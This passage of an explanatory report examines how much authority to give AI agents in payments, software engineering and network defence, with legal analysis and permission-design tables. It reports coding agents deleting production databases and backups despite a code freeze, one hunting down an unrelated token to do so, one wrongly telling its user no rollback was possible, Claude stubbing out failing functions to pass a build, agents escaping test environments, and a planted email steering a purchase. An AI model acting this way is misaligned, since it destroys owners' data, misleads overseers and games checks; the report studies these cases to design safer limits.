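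The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard backs tokens through Agent Pay or an equivalent. It does not support one-time virtual card numbers, which a shop can process like any other card. Under Agent Pay, both the shop and the card issuer know that an agent is involved, which should help a bank distinguish a real assistant from a thief with a stolen card. Mastercard also has a commercial interest, since it told analysts that agent payments create room for pricing.

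None of this shows whether the user has accepted the fare rules. AP2 doesn't specify what the checkout must contain, so the term "non-refundable" appears in what she signs only if the airline includes it. A payment token also doesn't let the assistant cancel a booking, which requires access to the airline's system or the user's help.

### Who pays for the assistant's mistakes?

US law accepted contracts made by software long before AI assistants existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. An electronic agent is closer to a tool than to a human agent, so if the assistant books a flight to Portland,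 Maine, when the user wanted Portland, Oregon, the airline can probably hold the user to the ticket.

A human travel agent who ignores a traveler's instructions might have to compensate her. If an AI assistant ignores them, her claim would be against the company that supplies it, whose terms of service may limit what she can recover.

The 1999 model law lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. That would help someone who typed 11 tickets instead of 1, but it is less clear that it would help someone whose own assistant made the error. A 2024 United Nations model law fits that case better. Under it, a company could not rely on an automated action that the user had no reason to expect if the company knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. An airline that sold one traveller's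 assistant forty seats on the same flight might therefore be unable to hold the traveller to the purchase. The rule would apply only in countries that enact the model law.

Card protections leave a similar gap when an assistant buys the wrong thing. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but a charge by someone who had the cardholder's permission generally does not count as unauthorised. OpenAI promises that its wallet preserves existing protections for eligible disputes, and The Paypers gives claims over defective items as an example. It would be harder to make such a claim over a valid ticket to the wrong city.

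AP2 leaves the process for resolving disputes to others, but its mandates and receipts would help to establish what happened:

| What went wrong | What the records would show | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved the flight to Maine without noticing | Her signature on that exact flight | The user |
| The airline sold a $450 ticket when her limit was $400 | A purchase outside the limits she signed | The airline or the payment companies, which should have rejected it |
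| The airline issued a ticket for a different flight | A ticket that does not match the checkout | The airline |
| A planted email led the assistant to buy a useless ticket within her limits | A valid mandate | Unclear, but probably the user at first |

A record that proves an airline overcharged a user can also prove that she approved the wrong flight. If she approves purchases without reading them, better records could weaken her position in a dispute.

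### When a company refuses the assistant

Even if the user and the assistant agree on everything, the company on the other side may not want to deal with software. In the leading US case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in users' Amazon accounts. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the account holders had given theirs.

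On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place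 in September.

The ruling covers only the anti-hacking laws at an early stage of the case, and the result could change if a company controls its agent more closely or its servers contact the website directly. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. In the Portland example, the user is the one who agreed to the airline's terms, so if those terms ban agents, she could be in breach even if the assistant never mentioned the ban.

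Amazon has since relied more on contract law and on blocking. On 20 September it blocked Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant, and customers saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Amazon argues that assistants should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. But Amazon also has a shopping business to protect, and Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) suggests that assistants could hurt its advertising sales.

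Amazon amended its lawsuit against Perplexity the next day. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Since the appeals court relied on the route the traffic took, an assistant that works differently on a phone could get a different result.

The appeals ruling also does little to encourage delegation. Websites can more easily recognise and limit an assistant that runs on its maker's servers under its own identity. But Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when their traffic doesn't pass through the user's computer, so a company can be safer under the anti-hacking laws if its assistant looks just like the user.

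### One approval or many?

Most people do not want an assistant to spend their money unchecked. In a survey by the identity company Okta, cited by Digiday, 67% said they were unlikely to let an AI agent complete a purchase without reviewing it, and 41% would not do so at all. Among early adopters, 62% would allow it. But if the assistant asks about everything, a fare can rise while it waits for an answer, and the user may stop reading its prompts.

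The Portland trip involves four purchases, and the user could authorise them in several ways:

| What the user authorises | Approvals | Most the assistant could spend without asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Each purchase separately | 4 | $0 |
| The flight separately, and up to $600 in total for everything else | 2 | $600 |
| Up to $1,000 in total | 1 | $1,000 |
| Up to $500 per purchase, with no total | 1 | $5,000 if it makes ten purchases |
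| A saved card with an $8,000 credit limit | 1 | $8,000 |

Two approvals seem best here. The flight is expensive and she probably can't undo the purchase, so it is worth her attention. If the hotel allows free cancellation and she notices a mistake in time, she might lose only the $100 for transfers on everything else. Walmart offers a simpler version to its own shoppers, who can cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200.

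Software can check every payment against the mandate and involve the user only when something falls outside it, so she can give fewer approvals without reducing the number of checks. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding whether an action is authorised each time an agent uses a tool, instead of trusting the agent after one login. They also want the software to consider where the reason for an action came from. A hotel payment that follows from the user's request could then go through, while a "deposit" that first appeared in an email would need her approval.

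A spending limit can miss commitments that cost nothing at first, such as a free month in a travel club that starts charging in April. Like the café's electricity contract, the membership would continue after the assistant's authority ended, so agreements that renew automatically should need the user's own approval.

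## What access does an AI software engineer need?

A coding agent mostly works on its principal's own systems, unlike a travel assistant, which acts on other companies' systems under their rules. The principal can therefore set each of the coding agent's permissions separately.

Suppose the tea shop's website sometimes charges customers twice for delivery, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix the error. The code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every earlier version. The agent reads the code and makes its fix on a branch, a separate copy that does not affect the website. It then runs the tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves correctly, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch to the main version. Someone merges the pull request, and deployment puts the new version into production, the machines that serve customers.

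| Permission | Work it allows | Who could do it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Finding the fault and planning a change | Nobody, if the agent is to help at all |
| Write to a separate branch | Drafting the fix | A person, by copying the agent's suggestions |
| Run tests | Checking the fix and correcting it | A test service that reports the results |
| Merge | Adding the fix to the main version | A reviewer |
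| Deploy | Giving customers the new version | A release service, once a person agrees |
| Change production data | Correcting customers' records | A person who runs a script the agent wrote |
| Hold secrets, such as passwords and keys | Using other systems directly | A service that adds the key without showing it |
| Change permission settings | Granting access or removing a rule | An administrator |

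The agent needs the first three permissions to fix the fault. Without the others, the fix is delayed until the owner or a service acts. Correcting the records of customers who paid twice is harder because it means changing production data. But the agent can write the correction as a script and test it on a copy filled with invented customers, and the owner can then run it.

Some jobs need more access. If the website fails at three in the morning, an agent that cannot deploy can only prepare a repair and wake somebody up. The owner could let it restore the previous version but deploy nothing else.

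### Keeping the higher permissions away from the agent

Branch protection is a setting on the code-hosting service that blocks direct changes to the main version. It can require a pull request, passing tests and an approving review from someone other than the author. The service enforces these rules, so they hold even when an agent ignores its instructions. However, an agent using the owner's login can usually switch the protection off. An agent with its own account and access to the owner's could also open a pull request from one account and approve it from the other.

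Permission to run tests can expose production secrets. A test service executes whatever code is on the branch, so if the service has the production password, an agent can write a "test" that reads it. An agent with only the second and third permissions then has the seventh as well. The owner can prevent this by keeping production secrets out of the test service and requiring her approval for any change to its configuration.

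A staged release limits the damage from faults that get past the tests. If a site with 100,000 customers gives a new version to 1% of them for an hour, at most 1,000 people encounter the fault before the site returns to the old version. Going back restores the code but not any records the faulty version has overwritten, so the site also needs backups, stored where the agent's credentials cannot delete them. Short-lived credentials also limit damage. If the release service gets a new key for each deployment and the key expires after fifteen minutes, there is no long-lived key in a file for an agent to find.

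Coding agents also have their own permission settings. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs commands that could change something, though users can approve commands in advance or turn off the prompts. OpenAI's Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, which limits where they can write and whether they can use the network. Both also have a mode in which they can only read and plan.

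Many projects have a rule file with instructions such as "never touch the live database". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that such files only guide the model, so later text can override them. The paper studied general-purpose assistants that people run on their own machines. It left out coding agents because they run in more tightly controlled environments, but written rules have the same weakness there. A sandbox is stronger because the operating system enforces it. However, a sandboxed agent can still delete things outside the sandbox if it can reach the hosting company's servers and finds a valid key.

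### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. According to SFist (2025), it then wrote that it had "panicked" and had disregarded an order to show every proposed change first, though a model's own account is poor evidence of why it acted. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

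Building the application required a database, but not the production database, which held real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically separate development and production databases and give users a planning-only mode. The separation matters more than the planning mode, because the freeze had been only an instruction to an agent that could still break it.

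In a similar case in April 2026, an agent used a permission that its owner did not know it could reach. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its agent, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The agent decided to fix a problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a credential that would allow this, and found a token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it worked for every operation at Railway, the hosting company. The Daily WTF quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the company would never have stored the token if it had known this.

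The deletion removed the production database and its backups, which were on the same volume. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, said the next recoverable copy was three months old. Railway has since recovered the data, according to daily.dev.

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its interface for other programs deleted data immediately, and release scripts had come to depend on that. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident that both routes now have the 48-hour delay. In the exposure formula, a deletion therefore no longer counts as an irreversible commitment, as long as someone notices it within two days. A rental firm will notice missing bookings within minutes, but an old archive that nobody opens could be permanently lost before anyone looks.

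Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes the third case. Alexey Grigorev wanted a new website to share servers and other infrastructure with an existing one, although Claude Code recommended keeping them apart. He had the agent use Terraform, a tool that builds or destroys whole setups from a written description. Because a file was missing, the agent created duplicates. When Grigorev supplied the file, which also described the existing site, the agent destroyed everything listed in it, including a database with 2.5 years of records. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive steps himself.

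Two cases from the summer and autumn of 2026 involved test copies. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked an agent to rebuild a test copy of his project and leave the originals alone. However, 614 folders in the copy were pointers to his live files. The agent's cleanup followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with the stored history that could have restored them.

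| Case | The task | Permission the task did not need | What became of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Build an application | Deleting from the production database | The owner recovered it |
| PocketOS | Work in staging | Deleting production storage, through a token meant for web addresses | The hosting company recovered it |
| Grigorev | Set up a second website and remove duplicates | Destroying the first website and its snapshots | Amazon restored it |
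| Opus 5 database | Work on a test database | Changing the production database | Partly lost |
| 48,218 files | Rebuild a test copy | Deleting from the live folder | Apparently lost |

Reading the live data, for example to copy it, might have helped with some of these tasks, but none of them involved deleting it. With read-only access to the live folder, the last developer's agent could still have rebuilt the copy, and the cleanup would have stopped with an error.

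Recovery in these cases often depended on luck. Lemkin had been told that no rollback was possible, and in two other cases the owner needed the hosting company to find a copy. The cases reached the news because they went badly, and nobody has counted the similar jobs that went well, so they don't show how often agents cause such losses.

The same problem occurs outside programming. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

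### One engineer and a million new lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The work ran from 3 to 14 May and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He is describing his employer's product, but the code and its history are public.

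He ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, one copy of Claude wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

For the translation, the copies needed permission to read code, write to a branch and run tests. Sumner did the merging. Two minutes into the first full run, several copies used commands that set aside or discarded work the others had not yet saved. Sumner changed the instructions to forbid those commands, and the run continued. Some of Bun's tests deliberately use up all of a machine's network connections, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner wrote that these needed "stronger isolation" than instructions, so he had the operating system limit how much memory and processing power they could use. The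 machine still crashed several times.

The finished pull request added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 2,000 hours to read it, or roughly a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original, but he mainly checked that the process was working: that the reviewing copies caught real discrepancies, that the tests were running, and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. The tests make more than a million checks and were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the translation did not have to change them. When every test passed on all six platforms, he merged the pull request.

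The tests and the reviewing copies missed at least 19 faults, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside a check called an assertion in every version of the program, while the Rust equivalent leaves that code out of the version users get. The code inside one assertion also did necessary work, so a feature that updates web pages during development broke for some projects, although it worked in the version Bun's programmers use for debugging. A reviewer comparing the Zig and Rust code would see a faithful translation. The reviewers were also copies of the model that had written the code, so, like Claudius and its AI CEO, they may have been prone to the same mistakes.

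Sumner wrote that he was confident enough to merge the Rust version but not yet to release it. Claude Code began using it on 17 June, and other users could install a test build. In July, Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun build that had not yet been publicly released. Between the merge and Sumner's July post, Bun went through 11 rounds of automated security review.

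### Who reviews twice as many pull requests?

Bun had one engineer watching one project closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of speeding up a whole company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

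Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Not all of this was due to AI, because the figure includes changes that affected the whole company. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own effect is a factor of 1.46, and some of their other methods give less. The size of the effect is uncertain because, although they compared each developer with their own earlier record, developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The firm also paid for the tools without limits, which makes it a favourable case.

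By the end, the firm had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Total volume had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers went from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where people's attention went:

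| What people did | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Late in the study, the firm also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

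He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common in the days after AI-written changes. These measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to modify or that only the AI understands.

Other evidence suggests that the firm is not unusual, though the pattern varies. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributions from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for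 those with it was typically only 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. If that is right, the lack of review is concentrated among the people who produce the most.

### Is human merging the last point of control?

Having a person decide what to merge gives people control only over changes that go through the repository. It probably gives the most control where merging triggers deployment automatically, because the merge is then the last approval before customers get the change. But none of the five deletions above needed a merge, and an agent with a production password can do the same damage even if the company reviews every line of its code.

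When release is a separate, later decision, a merged change can still be stopped. Sumner could have withdrawn the Rust version at any time before its public release, and the old version was still in the repository. A merge is usually easy to undo, but a change to the structure of a live database can be impossible to undo once new records have arrived, so a pull request that makes one deserves close attention even if it is short.

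Sumner's confidence in merging a million lines depended heavily on the tests, so anyone who could change them could have largely controlled his decision. When he asked for every part of the program to compile, that is, to translate without errors into a form a computer can run, Claude replaced the functions that failed with empty ones. He noticed and had the copies of Claude reviewing the code reject such workarounds. If the agents had also been free to delete tests, they could have produced a perfect test result by removing the ones that failed.

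An owner could therefore let automated checks approve routine changes and require a person to approve changes to tests, release settings, database structure, and the code that handles logins and payments. The hosting service can enforce this by file, so the agent does not decide which changes are routine. He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can go without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The firm they studied had enough reviewers to comment on about 65 of every 310 pull requests, and whether that is enough depends mostly on which ones they choose.

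## How much privilege does defending a network require?

A coding agent's fix can usually wait until a person merges it. An agent defending a company's network often has less time, because an intruder keeps working while the agent waits for permission. This time pressure is probably the best argument for giving an AI broad standing access.

### The case for broad access

Suppose a company has 2,000 computers and an AI agent watches them at night. An intruder who gets into one laptop will usually try to reach other machines from it. Security companies call the time this takes the breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*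 (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of entry.

Other incident-response firms have found similar changes. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, which covers more than 750 cases, the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks, then pass their access to another group that does the damage. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*. A security team that once had hours to respond to a minor alarm may now have almost no time.

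Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* cites an older industry rule that gives a team 1 minute to detect an intrusion, 10 minutes to investigate and 60 minutes to fix it. The table applies those times to the infected laptop and assumes that a person on call needs 30 minutes to wake up and log in.

| Who cuts off the laptop | Minutes after entry | Average breakout (29 minutes) | Fastest breakout (27 seconds) |
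|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, as soon as it detects the intruder | 1 | In time | Too late |
| A person on duty, after investigating | 11 | In time | Too late |
| A person on call, after waking up and investigating | 41 | Too late | Too late |
| A team that uses the full 60 minutes | 71 | Too late | Too late |

The agent also needs to see the whole network, because an intruder can hide in any part the agent can't see. Task-scoped permission suits this job badly because an attack could come at any time. The task has no end at which the permission could expire, and an agent that has to request access during an attack loses time it needs to respond.

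### What the speed figures leave out

The firms that publish these figures sell fast defence, and they count only the intrusions they observed or investigated. The hand-off figure also covers only the 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations in which hand-offs appeared, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Mandiant found that the median dwell time, or how long an intruder is inside before anyone notices, had increased because spies and insiders try to stay hidden. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) says it rose from 11 to 14 days, with espionage cases lasting up to four months. After 14 days, waiting half an hour for a person makes the intrusion only about 0.15% longer. Companies with intrusions this long mainly needed to notice the intruder sooner, and an agent can help by reading logs, without permission to change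 anything.

An agent's authority to act alone matters most when an intrusion is fast and nobody is on duty. Even then, an agent that takes a minute to detect an intruder would act too late in the 27-second case. The company can limit the damage in that case only by restricting in advance which other machines a laptop can reach.

### A ladder of six powers

The table lists the powers a defender might use, ordered roughly by how much of the network one action can affect. A domain is a group of computers and accounts that administrators manage from one central system.

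| Power | What acting quickly gains | What a mistake can do | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Finds the intruder sooner | Expose private data | End the access, though copies that have left the company stay out |
| Isolate one machine | Stops the intruder from spreading from it | Stop one person's work, or the equipment it runs | Reconnect it, usually in minutes |
| Disable an account | Makes a stolen login useless everywhere | Lock out an employee or stop a program that uses the account | Enable it again, usually in minutes |
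| Change firewall rules | Blocks hostile traffic to many machines | Cut off an office or customers, or let an intruder in | Restore the old rules, if staff can still reach the firewall |
| Install a patch | Closes a flaw before an attacker uses it | Crash every machine that receives it | Remove it, if the machine still starts |
| Administer the whole domain | Removes an intruder from everywhere | Any of the above on every machine | Possibly rebuild the network |

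Speed helps most with isolating machines and disabling accounts, which are also among the easiest actions to reverse. It helps least with administering the domain, where changes are harder to reverse. Staff may need domain administrator rights after a serious intrusion, for example to reset every password, but recovery takes hours or days, so waiting ten minutes for approval makes little difference. Giving an agent those rights permanently also makes it a valuable target, because anyone who takes over the agent controls the network.

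The order is only approximate, because disabling the account that runs the payroll system could do more harm than a bad patch on one laptop. Firewall changes also vary in risk. Blocking a harmless address inconveniences someone, while opening the wrong route could let an attacker in, so an agent can be allowed to block addresses but not to open routes.

Reading logs also needs some care, because logs contain personal data and text written by outsiders, such as email subject lines. An agent that reads logs and can also change the network has the three-way combination that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's budget scheme forbids. A company can avoid this by having one agent read the logs and report suspicious machines in a fixed format, and a second agent act on the reports without seeing the logs.

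### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 a CrowdStrike security product with deep access caused enormous damage, with no attacker or AI agent involved. The software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that kernel access lets the software see activity across the whole system, block harmful files as they reach the disk, and start before most other programs. So by the withholding test, removing that access would weaken the product. CrowdStrike moves functions out of the kernel when Windows allows it, but maintains that Windows can't yet support a robust security product that runs entirely outside the kernel, a conclusion in which the company has an obvious interest.

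On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released an update that described suspicious behaviour for its software to look for. The update required the software to check 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking updates also expected 21 values, so it let the update through. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they accepted anything in the 21st position.

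CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. TRT World's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices* (2024) describes grounded flights, broadcasters forced off air, and customers without healthcare or banking services.

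As at Knight Capital, stopping the fault didn't repair the damage it had already done. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for repairing machines by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. An exposure estimate based only on the 78 minutes the faulty update was live would have missed most of the harm.

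The argument for speed also helped cause the outage. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates about suspicious behaviour skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond to new threats quickly. But the update that caused the outage was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and that could probably have waited a few hours.

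CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over when they arrive. Starting with 1% of the machines would have reduced the number affected from 8.5 million to about 85,000, but the others would have waited longer for protection. An agent with authority to patch a whole network would face the same trade-off.

### Who applied the patches in DARPA's contest?

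DARPA, a US military research agency, spent two years running the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. The final was in August 2025, and Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, notes that the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. Seven systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results:

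| | Planted flaws | Real flaws found by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 63 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 (86%) | 18 |
| Patched | 43 (68% of the total, 80% of those found) | 11 |

DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so early reports give lower percentages. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. CyberScoop reports that all 11 patches for real flaws were in Java programs. The systems also found six real flaws in C programs but patched none.

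In the contest, the systems submitted patches for the organisers to score and had no live network to install them on. DARPA passed the real flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who decide which changes to accept. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the new version. The contest is good evidence that a system can find flaws and write patches with little more than permission to read code and run tests. It doesn't show whether an AI should install the patches. Installing them raises the same problems as deploying any other code.

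Installing patches faster can't prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists. According to Positive Technologies' summary of Mandiant's findings, attackers started using flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. In those cases, defenders could do better by finding the flaw first than by giving an agent permission to install patches immediately.

### Access to the most capable models

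In 2026 AI companies began giving defenders access to models they considered too dangerous to release widely. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, when the company announced it was adding about 150 more organisations.

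*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US technology firms that had this access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The US firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. This suggests the extra disclosures did not help attackers, though it isn't evidence of fewer attacks. Mosk warns that restricted access makes software security unequal between countries.

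OpenAI chose a broader programme, announcing in April that it would extend access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026)). In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to get strong models to defenders before attackers use AI at scale (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that models refused their requests.

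By the end of November, Daybreak Blue covered work such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, with fewer refusals on some models. Daybreak Red covered more advanced security testing and was open only to approved organisations. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, required separate approval. OpenAI requires users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. The reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them. After its agents escaped test environments during the summer, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

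These programmes control who can use a model, but not what it can do on a defender's network. A company approved for Daybreak Red could give its agent read-only access to one program or control of the whole domain. In the successes reported so far, people kept most of the powers on the ladder. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in router software. Researchers directed the work and tested the findings, and the manufacturer released the fixes.

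People may struggle to keep up with that division of labour. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel and prepared patches for them. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, writes that defenders can feel the AI companies have given them more work than they have resources for. Mosk's finding that repairs did not slow down is reassuring, but it concerns some of the world's largest technology firms, which are in a very different position from a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings.

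### Official advice on agents in critical systems

In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most uses of agents to defend a network.

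The agencies' detailed recommendations are easier to apply. They want organisations to classify an agent's actions by likely impact and reversibility, and to require a person's approval where a mistake would be serious, such as when resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should not be able to change its own privileges. It should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. The agencies also recommend separate roles for agents that read information and agents that act on it.

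In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent permission to change files on every device so that it can install security patches. An insider with no authority over the firewall asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, destroying records that investigators might need. Installing patches did not require access to those logs. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

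The agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the problem to a person, but this fits network defence less well. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that pays invoices, whereas an intruder will carry on while a defending agent waits. The defending agent needs a default action that limits the intruder and does little harm if the alarm is false.

### Authorising reversible responses in advance

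People can choose those actions before an attack. The agent then decides when to use them, without asking, while the security staff keep every other power. For the company with 2,000 computers, the rules might look like this:

| Power | What the agent may do alone | What needs a person first |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate machines | Isolate up to five office laptops at a time | Isolating servers or factory equipment |
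| Disable accounts | Disable up to five ordinary staff accounts at a time | Disabling administrators' accounts or accounts that run programs |
| Change firewall rules | Block one outside address for 24 hours | Opening a route or cutting off an office |
| Install patches | Update 20 test machines | Updating the other 1,980 |
| Administer the domain | Nothing | Everything |

The agent would have cut off the infected laptop after one minute, and the person on call could investigate afterwards. If the agent isolated five laptops and disabled five accounts, all by mistake, and staff reviewed each case within an hour, the company would lose up to ten hours of work. If a mistake stopped all 2,000 computers for an eight-hour day, the company would lose 16,000 hours.

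The agent does not need administrator passwords for any of this. It can send a request such as "isolate laptop 417" to a small service that holds the credentials, checks the request against its limits and carries it out. Someone who took over the agent could waste the staff's time but could not control the domain. A trade-only key protects an investor in the same way. The service should also keep at least one administrator's account and machine out of the agent's reach, so that staff can always reverse what the agent has done.

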